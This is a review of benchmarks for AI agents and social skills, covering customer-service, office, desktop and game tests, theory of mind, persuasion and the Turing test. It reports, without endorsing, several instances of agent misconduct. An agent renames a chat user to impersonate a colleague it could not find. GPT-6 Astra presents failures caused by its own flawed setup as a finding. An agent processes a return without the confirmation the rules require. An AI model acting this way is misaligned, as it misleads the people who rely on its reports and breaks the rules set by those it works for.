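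One of these customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to find her order, apply the shop's rules, do the sums and process the return. A program then checks that the shop's database is in the one correct state and that the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. The check is objective, but it misses some violations. For example, an agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the rules and can still pass.

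The next table combines the original results from June 2024 with figures that Anthropic published in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Published | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 81.2% | 58.4% |
| o1 | February 2025 | 73.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o | June 2024 | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | June 2024 | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | June 2024 | 21.7% | 14.0% |

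Claude's lead over o1 is weak evidence of a difference between the companies. The lead on the airline tasks is about two out of 50, and Anthropic had given Claude extra instructions that encouraged it to plan in writing. The 2025 comparison included no Google model. There is no human baseline, so it is unclear from the scores whether the models were worse at this work than a trained clerk.

Yao and colleagues also examined 36 shop conversations in which GPT-4o was at fault. In 55% of them, it gave the customer wrong information or put a wrong detail into an otherwise suitable tool call. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and GPT-4o failed to find the only lamp in the inventory that fit. In 25%, it chose the wrong kind of action. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per order, but GPT-4o exchanged one item before dealing with the second, which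 it then could not exchange. In the remaining 19%, it completed only part of a request.

Removing the written rules from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its score in the shop only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but lowered its score at the airline from 33.2% to 10.8%. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a model can mostly guess them, but it can't guess an airline's baggage allowance for each membership tier. A high score in the shop is therefore only weak evidence that a model follows rules.

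### Average success and pass^k

A company with thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. When k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate.

Two agents can both average 60% on ten tasks but differ in reliability. Suppose the first always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. The first agent's pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, is still 60%, while the second's is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. A business could give the first agent the six kinds of request it can handle and send the rest to people, but it couldn't safely give the second agent any requests.

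GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time, while its success on many others varied between attempts.

Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

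pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 50%, although the agent's average success rate is 75%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the second agent in the example, pass@8 is 99.9%. Pass@k is the relevant measure when a program can identify the correct attempt, as the proof checker Lean can in mathematics. It is not relevant to a customer whose flight the agent has wrongly canceled, because the customer doesn't benefit from other attempts that would have succeeded.

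Later versions of the test added technical support for mobile phones. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes 114 such tasks, in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide them through a repair. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, some tasks are still impossible to solve or have no single correct outcome, despite several revisions. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points between models may therefore not reflect a difference in ability.

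### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. The agent works as an employee, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays its colleagues, who have names, jobs and information the agent may need. The 175 tasks come from software development, project management, human resources, finance and other office work.

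Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them, and there is also a score with partial credit:

score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ if the task is complete

One task is to fill in part of a US tax form for research costs. The agent has to take figures from two files, consult a PDF of instructions, and ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. The form is worth five points and contacting Wong is worth three. An agent that contacts Wong but earns nothing for the form scores 19%. An agent that fills in the form perfectly without talking to anyone scores 31%. Both count as failures in the completion rate, although their weaknesses are nearly opposite.

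Xu and colleagues later added models from early 2025. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in full, with the number of tasks of each kind in brackets.

| Model | All (175) | Software (69) | Project management (28) | Human resources (29) | Administration (15) | Finance (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 37.7% | 39.3% | 34.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 30.4% | 42.9% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0% |
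| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 24.1% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 17.2% | 6.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 46, too small a difference to rank Google above Anthropic. OpenAI's low score is for GPT-4o, which was almost a year old by then and wasn't a reasoning model. The two newest models also ran on a later version of the scaffold. The table is therefore a poor comparison of companies, but the models' strengths look broadly alike, with much higher scores in software and project management than in finance and administration.

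Xu and colleagues found it striking that models did better at software engineering than at office chores, since people need more training for software engineering. They suggest that developers have concentrated on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. This would be a good example of uneven abilities, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure human performance because recruiting enough qualified workers would have cost too much. People completed each task only to check that it was possible. Some categories also contain few tasks, so a score of 8.3% in finance represents one task out of twelve.

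The failures they describe had quite different causes:

- In the document system, a welcome message covered the page, and the agent couldn't find the "x" that closed it.
- An agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi. The agent never contacted Chen and considered the task finished.
- Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name.

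The first agent failed at operating a website, partly because its scaffold presented web pages to the model as text. A rival scaffold that used images had less trouble with the pop-up but more often clicked on the wrong things. Asking Alex was a sensible use of the chat tool, but the agent missed what any new employee would understand from the answer. Renaming a user also took some skill with the software, but it was a failure of common sense, and arguably of honesty.

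Xu and colleagues concluded from low scores on tasks that required the chat system that models "still lack communication skills". The results for the two best models don't support this very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 29.1% of the chat tasks, against 30.3% of all tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also completed 29.1%, which was above its own average. Both did much worse on tasks that required the document system, completing 12.9% and 11.4% respectively. GPT-4o did do worse on chat tasks, completing 5.1% of them against 8.6% overall.

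The simulated colleagues may also have made the social part easier. They answer at once and, as far as the published conversations show, politely. In one conversation, an agent collecting equipment requests found that they exceeded the budget and persuaded a colleague to ask for less. A real colleague might have been harder to persuade.

### Controlling a desktop

Unlike the other two tests, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a measured human baseline. It consists of 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet, changing a browser setting, or moving information between programs. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the resulting files and settings. Computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks or the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task.

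In April 2024 the best model completed 12.2% of the tasks. The next table gives success rates by type of task. The text version of the screen is an accessibility tree, which lists the screen's buttons and other elements with their positions.

| | System settings and files | Office programs | Browser, email and media | Code and image editors | Several programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
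| Students | 75.0% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, text | 20.8% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 26.5% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 41.7% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o, screenshot only | 8.3% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The students did about equally well on every type of task, whereas GPT-4's success rate was seven times as high with code and image editors as with office programs. This is some of the clearest evidence that the models' abilities were uneven, because people and models did the same tasks under the same scoring rule. However, the human scores are averages, and a single student's results would be less even.

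The profile also changed with the input. GPT-4o's score on system tasks rose from 8.3% to 41.7% when it received the text version of the screen along with the screenshot. That is a rise from two tasks to ten out of only 24, but it is enough to turn a fairly even profile into a sharply uneven one.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because they ask for a feature that doesn't exist, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that reported every task as impossible would therefore score 8.1%, more than most of the 2024 models.

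Scores had improved a lot by early 2025. OpenAI announced in January that its Computer-Using Agent had completed 38.1% of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 28% in February. Both could take many more than the 15 steps Xie and colleagues had allowed, so not all of the improvement came from the models. OpenAI's agent still succeeded only about half as often as the students.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested related abilities in 2026 with the strategy video game Slay the Spire, in which a model must click the right things on the screen and play for a long time without help. Claude had struggled with the simpler game Pokémon in early 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from almost never winning at the basic difficulty to winning over 90% of games, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the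 highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The controls are the same at both levels, so operating the screen was evidently no longer the main obstacle.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

A success rate depends on which tasks a benchmark contains. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

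In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, meaning that the model failed about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. It doesn't mean that the model could work unsupervised for an hour or do whatever a person does in that time. METR found that models almost always completed tasks that take an expert under four minutes, but completed less than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

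The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. For o3, released in April 2025, it was 92 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures collected in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

These two numbers also provide a rough test of whether compounding errors explain the failures. If o3 had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 92 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The actual figure was a third lower. For GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the same assumption predicts 44 minutes, and METR measured 25. Both models therefore failed more short tasks than compounding errors would explain. Presumably some short tasks required something the models couldn't do at all, which has little to do with length.

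METR updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

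METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This combination of strong coding and weaker judgment is consistent with Toner's claim that training helps most where answers are easy to check. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgment is weaker but still improving.

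The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that no reasonable variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. However, the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Few people have time to do day-long tasks for an experiment, and after an earlier revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

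It is more doubtful that these horizons carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the estimates alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, which Naam plausibly attributes to real work being much messier than test tasks.

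### From wrong arguments to wrong inferences

Ritchie and colleagues at the AI data company Surge AI studied which kinds of mistakes remain as agents improve. In late 2025 they gave models 150 customer-support tasks at CoreCraft, a fictional online seller of computer parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19%, Gemini 3 Pro 40%, and GPT-5.2 61%, the highest score.

The researchers sorted the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting to surprises, keeping to the facts, and common sense. Weak models mostly failed at the first two. Asked to find high-priority tickets from gold and platinum customers, GPT-4o found the right customers but entered "high" as the tickets' status instead of their priority. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID number.

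The best models differed from the middle group in how well they adapted to surprises. In one task, a customer wanted a graphics card from Vortex Labs, which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro searched with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an empty result, it searched by product name instead. If agents can recover like this, a wrong step need not ruin the task, and errors compound much less over many steps.

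The strongest models failed mostly at common sense. One customer asked about a better graphics card and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account, although the customer was only saying who she was. In another task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a ticket from a parent who wanted a refund for something a child had ordered and who mentioned that the package had already arrived, but it didn't conclude that this was a return.

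The shift from tool use to common sense is believable, but Ritchie and colleagues didn't count how many failures fell into each level. Some shift would occur even if the models' common sense had stayed the same. A model that enters "gold" as an identification number never gets far enough to misunderstand Sarah Kim, so better tool use reveals existing weaknesses. The levels aren't strictly separate either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted well to the misspelled brand but listed some normal-priority tickets as high-priority in another task.

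### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

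The graders used a list of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The graders would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, because they thought only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand a task over. This threshold is a standard for acceptable work, not a measured human score, and a new employee working alone with one attempt might not reach it either.

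As on METR's tasks, the best models were good at coding and data analysis and worse at work that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It had clearly mastered basic tool use, since it wrote and ran the whole experiment, but it failed to identify its own setup as a possible cause of the strange results. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

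Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models led the trial and were roughly tied, so it gives little reason to think they have different strengths in office work. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trouble even with the well-defined tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees.

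Epoch originally included another task, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed it because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If tasks are removed once a model can do them, the average for the rest will understate how much of Epoch's work models can already do.

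## Tests of beliefs and emotions, and behaviour in conversation and games

By early 2025, leading models outscored most people on written tests about emotions. In five-minute text chats, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. But several reasoning models kept their points in games where everyone would have gained from sharing them, and GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner whose next move it could predict.

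Social skills include both knowing what other people believe and feel, which a written question can test, and acting well with them during a conversation or joint task. A model can have the knowledge and still act badly. For example, the agent that ignored Alex's suggestion in the simulated software company would very likely have answered a written question about it correctly.

### False beliefs and faux pas

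Psychologists measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, with short stories and questions. The best-known test is the false-belief task, which researchers use with young children. A typical story goes like this:

1. Anna and Ben are in the kitchen, and Anna puts her keys in a box.
2. Anna leaves.
3. While she is away, Ben moves the keys to a cupboard.
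4. Anna comes back for her keys.

In one story, Anna puts keys in a box and Ben moves them without her seeing. Anna will look in the box, so a model has to separate what she believes from what is true to answer correctly. In a control version, Ben moves a different object and the keys stay in the box. A model that names the last hiding place in the story gets both versions wrong, so researchers can tell that the mistake has little to do with beliefs. The control doesn't catch a model that names the first hiding place, because that answer is right in both versions.

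In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories and four other tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They ran each test in 15 separate chats per model in 2023 and compared the answers with those of 250 people. Because most of the tests were public, they also wrote new stories with the same logic but different content. Both models and people gave almost perfect answers to the old and new false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints and explaining stories involving misdirection.

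GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas, remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know something relevant. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful but usually replied that the story didn't say what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. This means it could make the inference but usually didn't commit to it when asked the original question.

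Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests, beat people on the faux pas test. Strachan and colleagues suspected a bias, because the right answer to the key question, whether the speaker knew what made the remark offensive, is always no. They wrote new stories, each with one version in which the remark implied that the speaker did know and a neutral version that left it open. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, while Llama 2 answered both versions in much the same way. Its high score on the original test apparently came from answering that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

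Earlier researchers had found that small changes to a false-belief story, such as making the box transparent, led models to fail. Strachan and colleagues confirmed this for the GPT models. They also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the changes. People therefore also make some of the mistakes that had seemed to show a lack of understanding in models.

### Emotional intelligence tests

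GPT-4 was an old model by early 2025. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) has more recent results. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave five tests to six models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.

Some questions are about what a person feels. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about what to do. In one, a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. The test-taker can choose to listen for a while at the risk of being late, cancel the meeting and have a coffee with him, or put him off until later in the week, among other choices.

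The table shows the average score of the six models and two sets of human scores. The original samples are the people, mostly university students, on whom psychologists first tried the tests. The later sample is 467 British and American adults whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited online for another part of their study. Each of these adults took one of the five tests, and the first two tests were shortened for this sample.

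| Test | What it asks | Models | Original samples | Later sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action in a difficult situation | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| STEU | What someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| GECo Regulation | How to think about an upsetting event at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
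| GECo Management | How to respond to someone else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | | 81% | 56% | 62% |

The models scored higher than people on every test, whichever human group is used for comparison, but the size of the lead is much less certain. On STEM, the original students averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 7 points, which puts the models 3.7 standard deviations above them. The later sample averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 14 points, which reduces the lead to 0.6 standard deviations. The shortened version may have been easier, so the second figure is probably too low. Even so, the two groups' scores would produce very different profiles in the jaggedness index.

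Memorized answers probably don't explain the models' lead. The full question lists for STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online, but the GECo Regulation questions are under copyright. The models led the original sample by 30 points on GECo Regulation, at least as much as on any of the public tests. Copies of the copyrighted questions may still have reached the training data, but if memorization were the main cause, the lead would probably be smaller on that test.

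GPT-4 could also write new tests of this kind. People averaged 63% on its versions and 62% on the originals, and raters found that 88% of its situations were not close to any in the originals. The quality varied, though. GPT-4's version of STEM was so easy that people scored 93%, and its version of GEMOK-Blends was so hard that they scored 47%.

These results give little reason to think that knowledge of emotions differed between companies' models. Average scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 84% for o1 and DeepSeek V3, and the models tended to do badly on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also their companies' smaller, cheaper models.

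It is less clear how much the tests reveal about behaviour. Experts or psychological theories determine the right answers, so a high score shows that a model knows what psychologists recommend. GECo Management asks people what they would most likely do, and someone who admits that they would rush off to the meeting may lose a point, but a model has no meeting to attend. Schlegel and colleagues point out that what people can do at their best in emotional situations often differs from what they usually do. EQ-Bench, an informal benchmark, uses role-play to test behaviour more directly.

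### Stories selected to make models fail

A more basic objection to these results is that models have read many similar stories and could be following a familiar pattern. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) present ExploreToM, a program designed to make such patterns less useful. It assembles stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact, and records what each character knows after every action. It can also add a character who watches in secret, or one who is distracted by a phone and misses what happens. The right answers come from this record, not from a language model's judgment.

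The program then searches for difficult stories. It extends a story by three actions, asks a model questions about the result, and gives priority to the versions that the model gets wrong. One question might be whether Anne thinks that Charles knows the apple is salted.

GPT-4o answered only 9% of questions correctly on the hardest type of story, in which people move objects between containers and between rooms, and 77% on stories about private conversations. The 9% figure is a misleading estimate of its ability because the search for stories, like the selection of puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, favored items that models fail. In a mixed sample of questions, GPT-4o got 61% right on stories chosen to be hard for it and 74% on stories chosen to be hard for another model, Mixtral. Even these stories were harder than randomly chosen ones would have been.

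About half of the questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, for example where Anne is now when everyone can see her. Answering these requires keeping track of what happened, but no understanding of differing beliefs. GPT-4o got 37% of them right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' knowledge differed. Much of its difficulty was therefore in keeping track of events, which is also necessary for working out who saw them.

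Sclar and colleagues didn't measure how well ordinary people do on their puzzles. They had 100 of the answers checked by hand and found 99% agreement, which suggests that a careful reader can solve the puzzles. This check doesn't measure how many mistakes people would make if they read quickly, and Strachan and colleagues' results with altered stories show that guessing is risky.

Sclar and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on these stories. Its score on ToMi, a standard set of false-belief questions, rose from 68% to 95%, but its score on FANToM, a test with much longer texts, stayed below 1%. Training on one kind of story evidently helps a lot on similar stories but may not help on other tests. A high score on a classic false-belief test could therefore partly reflect how many such stories a model has seen, even if the exact wording is new.

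Familiar tests do overstate how general the ability is, as the objection says, but that doesn't show the ability is fake. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* discusses the theory that people learn to reason about minds partly from language. If the statistics of words were enough to account for people's answers on a false-belief task, theory of mind could in principle come from exposure to language alone. In that case, a model that relies on patterns in text may work more like people do than the objection assumes.

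ExploreToM's results also come from models that answered without a long chain of reasoning. Writing down each event in order would probably help models with these stories. Reasoning models did improve on the social questions in ADeLe, a method that rates what each benchmark question demands.

### Passing as human

In the original version of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, played by psychology undergraduates and paid online participants. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

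The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A rate of 50% means that they couldn't tell the difference.

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
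| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like a shy, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who is into internet culture. The model was instructed to use some slang, leave out periods at the end of sentences, keep most replies under five words, and not pretend to know much about the world. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was still instructed to convince interrogators that it was human, but they identified it correctly almost two-thirds of the time.

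Credit for the pass could therefore belong to the people who wrote the persona as much as to the model. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train a model to behave this way permanently. That is reasonable when judging what GPT-4.5 could do, but the 36% is a better measure of how it behaved without detailed coaching.

A system can also pass as human without being tactful. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human in nearly a quarter of its games, slightly more often than GPT-4o, and some said it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. Interrogators who picked a witness because it lacked knowledge were among the most accurate, which helps to explain why the persona included ignorance.

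In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk, and the median game had only eight messages. The interrogators who did best said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Few people tried either tactic, so the high win rate partly reflects how people ordinarily chat. The results also can't be used to rank companies, because the main experiment included no model from Google or Anthropic. Jones and Bergen had picked GPT-4.5, Llama and the persona because they did best in a pilot with seven models and five sets of instructions.

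### Changing someone's mind

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested persuasion, a more practical social skill. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, was randomly assigned a side to defend, debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, and then rated their agreement again. In half the debates, the opponent had information about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

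GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than people without it: the odds that participants ended up closer to the opponent's side were 81% higher (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Comparing a debate against GPT-4 with a debate against a person, and excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.81/2.81). The average difference was modest, about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

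Without personal information, GPT-4's odds of persuading someone were 22% higher than a human's, but the margin of error ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so the two may have been equally persuasive. People who received personal information were no more persuasive than people who didn't.

The original article concluded that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew this conclusion because of a calculation error. The corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without the information could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The comparison with human opponents still stands, but it is now uncertain how much of GPT-4's advantage came from tailoring its arguments.

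GPT-4 was persuasive even though about three-quarters of the people who debated it realized it was an AI, so a model doesn't have to pass as human to change someone's mind. GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts, which suit a structured debate, while people told more stories and expressed more support and trust. The experiment measured opinions only immediately after the debate, so it doesn't show whether the changes lasted. Being persuasive also doesn't necessarily make a model honest or a good listener.

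### Repeated games

Economists study cooperation with simple games in which each player's points depend on what both players do. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play 144 different two-player games for ten rounds each. GPT-4 earned 99% of the points it could have in games where both players want the same outcome, 87% in the family of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 80% in games where the players have to agree on an option but prefer different ones.

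In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore always earns a player more points within a single round, although both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine, which earned it 90 points and its partner 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82. GPT-4 scored highly in this family of games by playing selfishly, and the scoring counted only its own points.

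In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go together, the one who prefers that event gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they go separately, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favorite every time. The players met in only five of the ten rounds, which gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35. Taking turns would have given each of them 85.

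GPT-4 lost points because it did not adapt its moves, even though it could recognize its partner's pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, and when it observed the same game between two other players, it did so from the third. Asking GPT-4 to predict the next move before choosing its own was enough to make it take turns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it also became more forgiving after it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

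The added prediction step also helped with human partners. Among 195 people who played both games with GPT-4, those whose opponent predicted their move before choosing its own coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes and were more likely to believe they were playing with a person. Nobody played with another human, so the experiment has no human baseline. The models tested were old, including Claude 2 and Llama 2, and had to answer with a single token, so these results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of early 2025.

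### Reasoning and cooperation

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested reasoning models on games including the public goods game. In this game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pool. The points in the pool double, and all four players share them equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them, so a player always ends up with more by keeping the points. But if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

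Li and Shirado also used a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the dictator game, in which a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. They ran each game 100 times per model.

| Model | Contributed in public goods game | Cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemma | Points given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47 |
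| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23% | 3% | 49 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% | 96% | 32 |

Reasoning models cooperated less than non-reasoning models in every family, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with thinking turned on or off, whereas o1 and GPT-4o may differ in more than reasoning. With thinking on, Claude still cooperated almost all the time. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, so a model can have a low cooperation rate without a long chain of thought.

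But reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 steps before choosing, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

These are among the clearest differences between companies' models in early 2025, and are much larger than the differences on emotional intelligence tests. However, they are differences in behaviour, and they don't form a simple scale from selfish to generous. Claude with extended thinking cooperated far more than o1 but gave away less in the dictator game. DeepSeek V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Li and Shirado cite earlier research which found that people tend to behave consistently across such games. If so, the models' behaviour was uneven by human standards, although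 no people played these particular versions.

A model with a low cooperation rate may still be able to cooperate. The instructions explained the points but set no goal and gave no information about the other players. A model that treats the game as a puzzle about earning the most points will keep its points, which is the textbook answer for a single round. Li and Shirado say they are not claiming that the models lack the capability for social intelligence, and they note that models can suggest cooperation when the instructions mention other people's interests.

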